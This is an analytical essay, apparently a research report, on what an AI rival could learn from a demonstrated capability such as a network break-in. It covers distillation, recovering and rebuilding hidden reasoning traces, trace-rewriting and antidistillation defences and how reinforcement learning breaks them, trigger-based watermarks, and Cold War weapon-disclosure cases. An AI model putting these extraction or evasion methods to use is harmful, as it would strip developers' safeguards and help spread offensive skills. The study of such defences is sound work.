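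Some of what passes from teacher to student still looks like style. Li and colleagues found that the words whose use changed most were ones like "wait" and "but". *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) tested whether such words matter by stopping a distilled 32-billion-parameter model from writing them. Its score on the 2025 AIME fell by 28.2%, so a turn of phrase in a reasoning trace can be part of the skill, as the s1 team's use of "Wait" had suggested. But its results stayed well above those of the model it started from, so the student had also learned something that did not depend on those words.

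### Copied skills on unfamiliar tasks

A rival that copied a break-in would want to use the skill on networks that the demonstrator never attacked. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares a student with its teacher on tasks unlike those in the student's training. The student had 8 billion parameters and had trained on 37 of the teacher's successful attempts. The teacher solved 20 of 44 unfamiliar tasks, while the student solved 9 in one run and 11 in another, about half as many. The student's two runs together solved 14, so a second attempt made up part of the difference but used more computation.

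A student can also get worse at tasks that its teacher's examples did not cover. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on writing long logical formulas in a strict format. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter R1 student scored 50.8%, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 69.9%. R1's other Qwen-based students also scored lower than ordinary models of their size. The paper's explanation is that R1's training had not focused on such formulas, so its examples contained little about them. This comparison does not measure the gap between the students and R1.

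The OpenThoughts student was similarly uneven on tests that its developers set aside until their experiments were over. Guha and colleagues report that its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 2.0% to 42.7%, while its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. The competition was new to the student but called for the kind of reasoning that filled its training set.

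Students can also inherit a teacher's narrowness. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher was fitted so closely to one task that it did badly on others. Its student scored higher on that task than students of less specialised teachers, but failed on other tasks in the same way as the teacher. An AI that demonstrates a narrow skill may therefore pass on its weaknesses at other tasks.

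Other results are more favourable to the copier. *ActionOPD* (2026) describes training students on a teacher's choices rather than its exact words. In four pairings of teacher and student, the students scored 3.3 to 6.9 percentage points higher than the original models on tests excluded from training. The stronger teacher and the larger students gave better results, even when teacher and student came from different companies. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during a model's initial training improved its predictions more readily on unfamiliar text than on text like its training data.

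Some student models even outperform their teachers. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), students learned basic forms of reasoning, such as deduction, from symbolic exercises and then attempted realistic tasks. In one set of 16 students, 13 outscored the teacher, though much of the gain came from a few kinds of task.

The same question arises in the dispute over Chinese models. The White House memo of April 2026 claimed that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1 as an example. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 did worse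 on some tests missing from DeepSeek's own report, including a held-out programming test and a cybersecurity test. This might be a sign of shallow copying, but DeepSeek might equally have reported the tests on which its model did best.

### How much each kind of capability would leak

The table rates how much of a capability the rival would gain. "Measured" means an experiment tested something close to the case, though never with two AI systems in dispute. "Judgement" means the rating is inferred from related evidence.

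| Capability | A single display | Query access |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or answer, such as a password | High, if the display includes it (judgement) | High for the facts it asks about (judgement). About 6,000 answers also closed 7 of the 11 points between a student and ChatGPT on a factual test (measured) |
| A specific exploit | High, if the recording contains the working program or inputs and the rival can reconstruct them (judgement, with Buckeye as a possible case) | High, if the model agrees to supply or explain the exploit (judgement) |
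| A general reasoning skill | Low if the skill is new to the rival (judgement), but often high if its model already has the skill and does not use it (measured, in password-locked models) | High on familiar kinds of task (measured). Uneven on unfamiliar ones, with about half the teacher's successes in one small test (measured) |
| A search-heavy result | High for the result shown, low for the ability to find others (judgement) | Medium, because the rival can train on many results but must still pay for new searches (judgement) |
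| A capability resting on hardware | Low (judgement) | Low, although the rival can use the demonstrator's hardware while its access lasts (judgement) |

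## What a demonstrator can withhold, and what withholding costs

Several of those ratings depend on what the display includes, and the demonstrator controls part of that. It can hide its AI's reasoning, its commands or the finished exploit, or it can show altered versions that are harder to learn from. AI companies already do some of this to protect the models they sell. We can get a fair idea of how much a rival can still learn from their experience and a growing number of academic tests. This evidence is much less useful for judging whether the display would still deter the rival, because a company that sells answers doesn't need its competitors to fear it.

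### Hiding the reasoning trace

OpenAI's November 2026 study comes closest to the break-in case because it tested whether a student model could learn skills useful to an attacker from ordinary programming and defensive security work. Exact reasoning traces usually gave the student an advantage after fine-tuning.

Accounts differ on how far this advantage survived reinforcement learning. OKdiario reports that it survived only at the largest amount of computation tested and reversed at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports less precisely that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". An inference budget is the computation a trained model may spend on a task, so the condition seems to concern how long the students could think rather than how long they trained.

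One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student model to reason at length, which helps only if the model can generate enough text to finish. If so, hiding the traces mainly protects against rivals with plenty of computing power, since a rival with less would learn at least as much from the visible content.

The protection also lasts only while the traces stay hidden. In July 2026, independent researchers recovered hidden traces from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer recover them after the companies acknowledged their findings.

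OpenAI has since strengthened its defences and tested them with automated attacks by six AI models, which adapted to the responses they got. OpenAI reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

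Suppose these rates held outside the test and each success yielded one complete trace. A copier that wanted 1,000 traces, the number in the s1 experiment, would have needed about 1,900 attempts against the older model by the easier of the two routes. Against the newer model it would need about 110,000, which OpenAI would be much more likely to notice. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the figures cover only the kinds of attack its six models tried.

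This secrecy also harms honest customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that an AI agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it is misbehaving, so an operator who can't read the reasoning may let the agent run for longer.

Traces may become less useful to copiers anyway. Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on the later stages of model training at ByteDance, expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of readable text. He said this in a speech explaining why his company does not distil other developers' models, which appears in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026).

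### Rebuilding a trace from its summary

A rival that can't obtain the real reasoning trace may be able to write a substitute. Someone given a mathematics problem, its answer and a short account of the method can often fill in the missing steps, even if they could not have solved the problem alone. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to do this in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*.

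The researchers began with 10,000 questions and an openly available reasoning model whose traces they could read. A second model summarised those traces in the style of a commercial product. They then trained a third, which they call an inversion model, to generate a full trace from a question, answer and summary. Finally, they asked GPT-5.4 mini, which shows only answers and summaries, another 10,000 questions and had the inversion model write a plausible trace for each.

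An 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained on these invented traces scored 52.4% on MATH500, the set of competition problems used in the s1 and LIMO experiments. The same student trained only on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries scored 16.4%.

The 36-point gap probably overstates how much skill the student took from GPT-5.4 mini. Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning can make a student worse, and in a related experiment it lowered a Qwen model's score on the same test from 71.2% to 61.0%. The inversion model in the Llama experiment had also been trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so some of what the student learned may have come from R1.

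A second comparison addresses the last problem by having the inversion model learn from a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters. A Qwen student trained on the resulting traces scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, while one trained on the weak model's own traces scored 19.7%. GPT-5.4 mini's visible outputs therefore contributed something the weak model could not supply.

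Hiding the summaries as well might not help much. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt R1's traces and compared them with the originals. The overlap in wording was 53 out of 100 with summaries and 49 without. They think this measure understates the value of summaries, which make the rebuilt steps more coherent. The rebuilt traces did not have to be accurate to be useful, and some trained student models better than the originals, which contained dead ends.

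Further training makes even a rough substitute for a teacher's full traces good enough, at least for small models. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model with no special training for the job expanded a teacher's summaries into traces. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on these did worse at first than one trained on the full traces, but after both went through reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap between them on the harder mathematics tests. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

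This is because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Suppose a student makes 64 attempts at each problem. If full traces give it a 4% chance of solving a particular problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 93%. If rebuilt traces give it only a 2% chance per attempt, its chance of at least one success is still 73%. For a student with no help and a 0.1% chance per attempt, that figure is only 6%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why halving what a student learns from its teacher need not halve its final ability.

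The students in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only mathematics. OpenAI's study suggests that hidden traces may keep some of their value in cybersecurity when a student can think for long enough. But reinforcement learning, which a serious rival would use, shrank the advantage of exact traces in both studies.

### Showing the commands without the reasons

In the break-in case, the demonstrator could publish every command without the reasoning behind it. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, tested how much a student learns from such a record. They trained students on a teacher's actions, leaving the space for reasoning blank, and penalised them for drifting too far from their original behaviour. When later allowed to reason, the students reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher.

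The table shows the share of tasks that students completed in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

| Teacher | Student | What the student trained on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | Actions only | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-4B | Actions and short summaries of the reasoning | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-32B | Actions only | 12% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | Visible outputs and reasoning summaries | 7% | 48% |

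The recipe also worked in software engineering, where training on GPT-5.6 Luna's visible outputs and summaries raised the small student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real programs, from 3% to 28%. A rival can therefore still learn a good deal from a model that acts through commands, even if its full reasoning is hidden. Adding short summaries to the actions nearly doubled what the small student achieved, so a demonstrator that publishes commands has a strong reason to leave out even brief explanations. But these students learned from collections of recordings, and a rival with a single recording would have much less to learn from.

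Also hiding the commands deprives a rival of the most direct material to imitate, though a practised rival may still learn by watching the network change, as the rope-handling robots learned from images. A capable rival could also reverse-engineer a finished program, so a demonstrator would have to show only the result to leave it almost nothing to copy.

### Refusing some questions and rationing the rest

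Companies that sell query access can't show only results, because their customers pay for answers, but they can refuse to answer questions on whole subjects. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that stop it answering cybersecurity questions, and these reportedly kept a rival developer from using the model to improve its own model's cyber skills.

Refusing a request is easier to justify in a dangerous field than in an ordinary one like mathematics. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a copier who wants training material. Leaving steps out would hurt both, and the mathematician could move to a competitor. Even if the demonstrator refuses all dangerous questions, a copier could still learn part of the dangerous skill if harmless tasks teach it.

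Rationing answers would limit what a student can learn, but a limit on each account does little to stop a copier with thousands of accounts. The company has to recognise that requests from seemingly different customers come from the same copier, and Javaheri and colleagues judge from public reports that companies have so far done this only after the fact. OpenAI says its weekly actions against copying campaigns in 2026 have covered thousands to tens of thousands of accounts.

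A demonstrator that stages one break-in doesn't have this problem, because it decides how often the rival can watch. But the few things it shows have to be convincing.

### Altering what the rival sees

A company can change an output instead of hiding it, so that a reader still gets the answer but a rival's model trained on the output learns poorly. Antidistillation sampling does this while the company's model generates text. It uses a stand-in for the rival's model to estimate which tokens would make that model worse if it trained on them, and makes the company's model more likely to choose those tokens.

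In the earlier example, a teacher gives a probability of 0.6 to command A, 0.3 to command B and 0.1 to command C. If training on C would harm a student, the teacher could triple the weight on C, which would change the probabilities to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. But the teacher would then issue its lowest-ranked command a quarter of the time, so the method would harm the teacher too.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the student loses about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20%. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same figures, 38% and 19%, and adds that the altered text contains strange words and grammatical errors. It also reports that retraining the teacher's last layer preserved the teacher's ability to reason but lowered the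 student's performance by only about 4%.

Trace rewriting avoids harming the teacher model by changing its reasoning only after it has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a second model rewrites the reasoning while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. The team had another model propose instructions for the rewriter, tested them on stand-in students, and used the scores to generate better ones. Students trained on the rewritten traces lost up to 61.3% of their accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they were better at learning the faulty patterns.

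Li, Pan and colleagues take a similar approach, based on the theory that when people learn, badly presented material uses up attention they need for the subject. Their method keeps the final answer but reduces the trace to an outline, merges some steps and has the teacher model write the result out in dense, indirect prose.

Such tricks are harder to use when demonstrating a break-in. A vague mathematical explanation can still end in the right answer, but a command has to work on the target machine. The demonstrator could add pointless commands to its recording, but a rival could find out which ones to drop by practising on a similar network. These are inferences, because the experiments altered written solutions, not attacks.

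Rewriting the traces can also leave a mark that survives copying. Ma and colleagues hid an association between a trigger and a response in the teacher's traces. A student trained on them learned the association, so a few questions containing the trigger could reveal that it had learned from that teacher, with almost no false alarms. This doesn't prevent leakage, but a demonstrator could use it to detect leakage if it could question the rival's AI.

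### What the rival does after copying

These defences look weaker when a student keeps training. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after fine-tuning. But after reinforcement learning, students of the two milder versions did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest version did lasting harm to the student, and it also made the teacher very bad. The team thinks even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept.

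They know of no earlier study of copying that put students through reinforcement learning after distillation. The 61.3% loss from trace rewriting might therefore shrink too, though nobody has shown that it does.

Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that it is meaningless to call a defence effective without saying which copier it is meant to stop. They describe a copier by its query budget, its data budget and its interface. The query budget is the total number of requests it can make, and the data budget is the number of different questions it has available. The interface is everything the company lets the copier control or see, such as whether it can write the opening words of the model's answer or read token probabilities. They do not count anything the copier does on its own machines.

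Separating the two budgets matters because good questions are often harder to get than extra requests. A copier with 5,000 questions and 10,000 requests can repeat the questions that got wrong answers. In most tests of altered outputs, including those of trace rewriting, the copier asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back.

The ETH team repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with 5,231 arithmetic problems, but let the copier delete repetitive passages from the answers before training. Deleting them requires no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence, yet it raised the student model's accuracy significantly. The team also varied whether the copier could write the start of an answer, a feature Anthropic removed starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. They conclude that small, realistic changes like these are enough to reverse a conclusion about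 whether a defence works.

A demonstrator faces a worse version of this problem because it may know little about its rival's computing power or later training. If it tests an altered recording on a weak student and concludes that the recording is safe, it may show more than it would have without the defence.

### Hiding detail and being believed

A display has to convince as well as conceal. How far it changes a rival's mind depends on how easily a demonstrator without the skill could have staged the same thing. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the demonstrator can break into networks, and that a demonstrator with the skill always succeeds. If the rival sees only that a network belonging to the demonstrator has fallen, it may reckon that a bluffer could arrange this half the time, for example by planting a password. Its estimate then rises only to 33%:

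0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

If the rival sees every command and thinks a bluffer could have faked the recording only one time in twenty, its estimate that the claim is true rises to 83%. Without the extra detail, the rival would probably dismiss the claim.

A demonstrator should first hide the details that do more to help a rival learn than to convince the audience. The reasoning trace is the clearest case. Zhang and colleagues' inversion model can write a plausible trace for an answer that somebody else produced, so a trace is poor evidence that an AI worked anything out, and the demonstrator loses little credibility by withholding it. But withholding it may also give little protection against a rival that can see the commands and train further.

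The commands are different because the rival can run them on a similar network and see whether they work. That check makes them convincing, but a rival that has completed it has a working copy of the attack. The demonstrator can alter the display, but if it performs 20% worse to spoil its rival's training data, it looks less dangerous, and if it explains the attack in dense, evasive prose, the explanation may look like a bluff.

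Better test conditions can sometimes replace detail. If a neutral party sets up the network and reports only whether the attack succeeded, the demonstrator can no longer plant a password. If the rival again thinks a bluffer could succeed only one time in twenty, its estimate rises to the same 83% without seeing any commands. The rival can't provide the network itself, because it could then record everything that happened on its machines. Both sides would have to trust the neutral party, which would see the details withheld from the rival.

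The demonstrator can also make a claim first and release the details later. Suppose its AI has found a flaw in a widely used program and written an exploit. The demonstrator publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the exploit file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. The same file always produces the same string, and there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a different file that matches it. The demonstrator then reports the flaw to the program's maker and releases the file once a patch is available. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the exploit existed when the string was published, before the patch could have revealed the flaw.

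A match between the released file and the string published earlier does not show that an AI wrote the exploit, how many attempts failed first, or whether the demonstrator could find another. Until the release, the rival has only the demonstrator's word that the file contains an exploit at all. Delaying the release until a patch exists limits leakage, but a demonstrator that expects an attack this week can't wait that long to convince its rival.

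## How much states give away when they show weapons

Long before AI companies existed, states had to decide what to show their rivals. Like those companies, they needed to convince an audience of what they could do without teaching it to do the same. Rivals have seldom been able to build a weapon just from seeing it, but they could often find a way to make the weapon less effective.

### When a state reveals a secret weapon

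In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long examine the choice between hiding and revealing what they call clandestine capabilities, which lose much of their military value once an opponent finds and repairs the weakness they depend on. A new tank still works after the enemy hears about it, but an exploit may stop working altogether. A state may lose such a capability by revealing it, but it gains nothing politically while the capability stays hidden, because its rivals underestimate how strong it is.

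Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal clandestine military capabilities. According to *Conceal or Reveal?*, revealing them can benefit a state during a long peacetime competition, depending on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary is likely to respond. According to the article's summary, states are more likely to signal when a capability "can potentially be duplicated". Long explains in International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* that uniqueness refers to the holder's own "portfolio of capabilities", so "duplicated" does not mean copied by the rival. A state that has several ways to do the same job can still do it after losing one.

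The case for secrecy is clearest when the holder cannot replace a capability and the rival can cheaply counter it. Green and Long (2017) give the example of CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command electronically, which the United States kept secret. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying. This revealed that the Americans could listen to Soviet air defences, but they had other ways to do so, and new codes and procedures would have been expensive for a Soviet service that was likely to resist them.

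Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s, the United States had few other ways to get warning of Soviet preparations for war. American leaders also thought the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily, for instance by making their submarines quieter, so the United States kept the capability secret.

The Soviets found out anyway. CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* recounts that John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold them cryptographic material from at least 1967. Long says they then built missiles with a much longer range, which let their submarines stay close to home, protected by Soviet forces. Holmes gives a more complicated explanation, in which better missiles also let the Soviets act on a long-standing preference for defence.

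By the 1980s, the Americans had regained some of this ability, and their admirals openly discussed it in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines however much they learned. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and persuade them that it was too high to climb.

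Long considers this display fairly effective, but the confidence behind it may have been misplaced. In *The Third Battle*, a history of American anti-submarine warfare, Cote calls 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" and 1980 to 1990 a period of "acoustic parity". That suggests Soviet submarines were becoming about as hard to hear as American ones while the admirals were advertising their lead. Anyone who demonstrates a capability can likewise misjudge how long a rival will take to respond.

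Green and Long expect revealing a capability to be less useful in a crisis, because a rival can back down, repair the weaknesses that the display exposed, and reopen the dispute two years later. In *Getting More Deterrence out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Lewis (1989) argues that a technical surprise mostly impresses junior specialists, whose reports may lose their force before they reach leaders. Leaders also usually enter a crisis for political reasons, which a new estimate of the military balance does not remove.

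In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more hopeful about crises. They identify three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability: to substitute for military action, to lower the risk when both sides are threatening war, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

### The risk of spreading the technology

Green and Long's two conditions concern what the holder of a capability would lose to a countermeasure, not the risk that a rival will acquire the capability for itself. David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to Green and Long in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange about the danger that technology will spread.

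The danger that a rival will learn the method weakens the argument from uniqueness. Suppose the demonstrator knows three ways to break into a network and reveals one. The demonstrator still has two if the rival only repairs the flaw. But if the rival also learns the revealed method, having two others doesn't protect the demonstrator, or anyone else, from an attack that uses it.

In the early 1950s, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, which compared a new American bomber that could reach deep into the Soviet Union with a revolutionary new submarine. Brodie thought the bomber would impress the Soviets far more. Showing them the submarine would probably backfire, because they could hope to copy it and had more use for submarines than the Americans did.

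Brodie also recalled Lord St Vincent, a British admiral who in 1805 called the prime minister, William Pitt, a fool for encouraging experiments with submarines. Britain already commanded the seas and did not need submarines, but it could lose that command if they worked. On this reasoning, leakage harms a demonstrator most when the rival has more use for the skill than the demonstrator.

Green and Long's own case suggests that diffusion may be less of a worry than countermeasures. They describe the Soviets responding to Walker's betrayal by protecting their submarines, which is a countermeasure. Knowing that the Americans could track submarines did not give the Soviets the ships, underwater microphones and trained crews needed to do the same. If most secret weapons are like this, states can largely ignore leakage and worry about countermeasures, but that depends on how much a rival can copy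 from what it sees.

### From seeing a weapon to building one

Brodie thought that the most important secret about many weapons was that they existed. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the atomic bomb's existence and made the Soviets intensely eager to build their own. After that, he argued, a rival would learn little more of value unless it obtained blueprints, detailed photographs, accounts of research problems and their solutions, descriptions of the production process, or an actual weapon.

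A state may not copy a rival's weapon even after seeing it used up close. In 1864, Prussia and Austria fought together against Denmark, and the Prussian soldiers used the needle-gun, a rifle they could load quickly while lying down. The Austrians were able to see its advantages but did not adopt it, and two years later it helped the Prussians defeat them at Sadowa.

Copying could be quick when the inventor cooperated. The German company Krupp developed a much stronger armour plate in 1895, and within three years every navy in the world was fitting it to new ships. The American manufacturers bought a licence and learned the process from Krupp.

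During the Second World War, the US Navy used a proximity fuze that made a shell explode when it came near an aircraft. The Navy worried more about the enemy recovering a fuze than about the enemy seeing it used. For almost two years, the Americans fired these shells only at sea, where the enemy could not recover duds. A Japanese airman who survived would have noticed only that the shells seemed remarkably well timed.

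The best-known successful copy is the Soviet Tu-4, based on the American B-29 bomber. The Soviet Union had asked its American ally for B-29s, and the Americans had refused. Then, from July 1944, three B-29s that had been bombing Japanese targets made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The Soviet Union, still neutral in the war with Japan, kept them.

In June 1945, Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the American B-29 bomber. Tupolev's engineers had three B-29s. They took one apart and measured its components, flew another, and kept the third for reference. They still had to adapt the design, since American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch and Soviet factories worked in millimetres. They also used Soviet engines and guns. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947.

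That August, three of the new bombers flew over an air show near Moscow. Foreign observers could have taken them for the three captured B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version of the same design. The number of aircraft made the display convincing, so the Soviets did not have to let anyone inspect one.

The Soviets flew a copy less than three years after the first landing, but they had whole aircraft to take apart. The next table compares this with other cases. The intervals run from different starting points, and not every result was an exact copy, so they are only a rough measure of the delay.

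| Original | Later version | What the later builder had | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krupp armour (1895) | American armour | The process, under licence | Up to 3 years |
| British battleship *Dreadnought* (1906) | German battleship *Nassau* (1909) | General knowledge of the ship, and a strong shipbuilding industry | About 3 years between entries into service |
| B-29 bomber | Tu-4 | Three complete aircraft | Just under 3 years from first landing to first flight |
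| American plutonium bomb (1945) | First Soviet bomb (1949) | Detailed design information from spies | 4 years between first tests |
| European uranium centrifuge | Pakistani centrifuge | Stolen, incomplete plans | About 6 years to complete the design |
| American stealth aircraft (shown in 1988) | Chinese J-20 fighter (2011) | Photographs, published research and stolen data | 22 years from public display to first flight |

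Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a leading weapon is now much harder than it was a century ago. When Germany set out to match the *Dreadnought*, it could use skills its steelmakers and engineers already had from other work. A modern fighter combines so many advanced parts that a small flaw in one can spoil the aircraft's performance. Its makers need experience with fighters, which a strong civilian industry doesn't provide. China had access to stolen American data and still relied on Russian engines for its early J-20s.

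The Tu-4 is consistent with this argument, since it was a close copy of a simpler machine by a country that already built large aircraft. The 22 years in the table don't prove the argument, because China had far less money and industry in 1988 than it did later and would have needed many years even if copying were not especially difficult. China also may not need to match American fighters, because somewhat worse aircraft could still be dangerous in large numbers.

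### What nuclear designers could not write down

Even the plans leave out some of what a copier needs. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The designers relied on computer simulations that simplified the physics, and had to judge when to trust the results. They learned this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with test explosions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing ended and the designers retired without training successors, the skill could die out even though the documents survived. A later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

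The early history of the bomb fits their account. The Americans tested a bomb about three years after starting the Manhattan Project in 1942. The Soviets had a detailed description of the American design but took four years from the end of the war. Britain took more than five years from its decision to build a bomb in 1947, although British scientists had worked on the American one. Knowing the design therefore did not make either programme faster than the Manhattan Project, though both also had to produce plutonium and had fewer resources.

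Copying can even slow a programme down, as Pakistan's centrifuges show. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions.

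Pakistan dropped its own work on a simpler centrifuge to follow Khan's plans. By one estimate that Montgomery cites, Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took an average of two. The comparison exaggerates the harm from copying, because Khan's design was harder to build. North Korea did better by starting with a superior Pakistani design and making the parts itself.

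### Stealth aircraft on display

The American stealth aircraft of the 1980s were close to an ideal display because they impressed a rival that could not readily copy them. Their shape and materials made them very hard to detect by radar. The US government announced in 1980 that it could build such aircraft, but it operated the F-117 for about five years before releasing a photograph of it in November 1988. It unveiled the B-2 bomber the same month. In a 2021 War on the Rocks article, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a Washington defence institute, uses both aircraft as examples of successful disclosure and notes that the Soviets could not easily counter them.

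When the US Air Force unveiled the B-2, it kept guests in front of the aircraft so they could not see the back of its wing. The trade magazine *Aviation Week* hired a small plane and photographed the bomber from above. The pictures revealed its outline but not its materials, the production methods or the work needed to maintain its surface.

The Americans also tried to mislead the Soviets. According to Green and Long's 2017 essay, French intelligence had obtained documents showing which Western technologies the KGB wanted. The documents allegedly helped the Americans feed the Soviets false details about stealth while letting them learn that it worked. In 1988, the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough to anticipate the threat and perhaps to direct their research, but it had no evidence that they had built a system to counter it. The CIA's assessment concerns countermeasures rather than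 copying, and it comes from the side that ran the deception.

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, argues that an adversary can usually gather more information about a weapon once a state unveils it, but often not enough to respond effectively. The adversary tends to learn much more when the state uses the weapon in combat or loses one. An adversary that acquires a weapon can copy it or work out how to counter it. The Soviets recovered an American D-21B spy drone that landed on their territory in 1969, and the Americans acquired Soviet fighters from the 1970s onwards and used them to train American pilots.

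A state may even want its rival to react. The United States developed its B-1 bomber openly, and Mahnken says it expected the threat of low-flying bombers to keep the Soviets spending heavily on air defence. For much of the Cold War, the Soviets spent about 15% of their military budget on air defence. But the B-1 also influenced the Soviet Tu-160 bomber, which looks somewhat like it, so the display may have given the Soviets design ideas as well as costing them money.

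A copy that looks like the original may not perform as well. Holmes makes this point about Chinese destroyers that resemble American ones. Chinese specialists sometimes call these ships "China Aegis", after the American combat system, but outsiders can't easily tell in peacetime how well the systems inside them work. The crowd workers had a similar difficulty when they mistook a confident imitation of ChatGPT for the real thing.

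### States and machines compared

The table compares these cases with what earlier experiments and company reports suggest about AI. The right-hand column is partly inference, because no AI system has yet used a display of its capabilities to deter a rival AI.

| | A state shows a weapon | An AI system shows a skill |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival sees | Usually the weapon's exterior and its effects | Often the finished output or the commands, and sometimes the reasoning |
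| Whether this is training material | No, because engineers must first work out a design and a way to produce it | Yes, if it includes the steps, though one recording may teach little to a model that lacks the skill |
| What else the copier needs | Usually plans or an actual weapon, along with factories, materials and experienced staff | A capable model, chips, and often many more examples |
| Delay before the rival has a copy | Usually years, and sometimes decades | Perhaps hours for an exploit, and months for a skill that requires a new training run |
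| Cost of a further copy | Nearly the full cost of making another weapon | Almost nothing to copy the model, but each copy needs chips to run |

The largest difference is in the second row. A crowd watching an aircraft fly past sees the product of its designers' skill but never sees them use it, and a photograph of a B-2 does not teach a factory how to make one. When an AI breaks into a network, however, the commands it issues are themselves examples of the skill, and a rival can put them into its training data almost unchanged.

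A model's outputs can also pass on tacit knowledge. A nuclear designer who can't explain a judgement can't put it in a document for a spy to steal. A model's developers may be equally unable to explain how it chooses its next command, but a student model can learn to make similar choices from enough examples. DeepSeek's student models picked up much of R1's mathematical skill this way. The developers' own know-how about training stays hidden, as a nuclear designer's does.

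Query access gives a rival much of what Brodie thought a copier needed, because the rival can ask the teacher model the kind of question that a foreign engineer at an air show could not ask the designers. A single display reveals less, but if it shows the commands, it still gives a rival more usable detail than a flypast does.

Open-weight models follow the best closed ones by months, while China's first stealth fighter followed the American ones by decades. These delays are hard to compare fairly because developers would have made much of that progress without copying. A shorter delay also gives whoever showed the capability first less time to respond. The United States had years to improve its stealth aircraft before a rival flew anything comparable, but an AI company may have only until its rival finishes the next training run.

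A rival that has copied an AI skill can also spread it more easily than a copied weapon. The Soviets needed an aircraft industry to produce more than 800 Tu-4s, and any ally that wanted one had to receive a physical aircraft. A developer that releases its student model's weights lets anyone download them, including actors who never saw the original display. Allison and Herzog's concern about diffusion therefore applies more strongly to AI systems than to most of the weapons in Green and Long's study.

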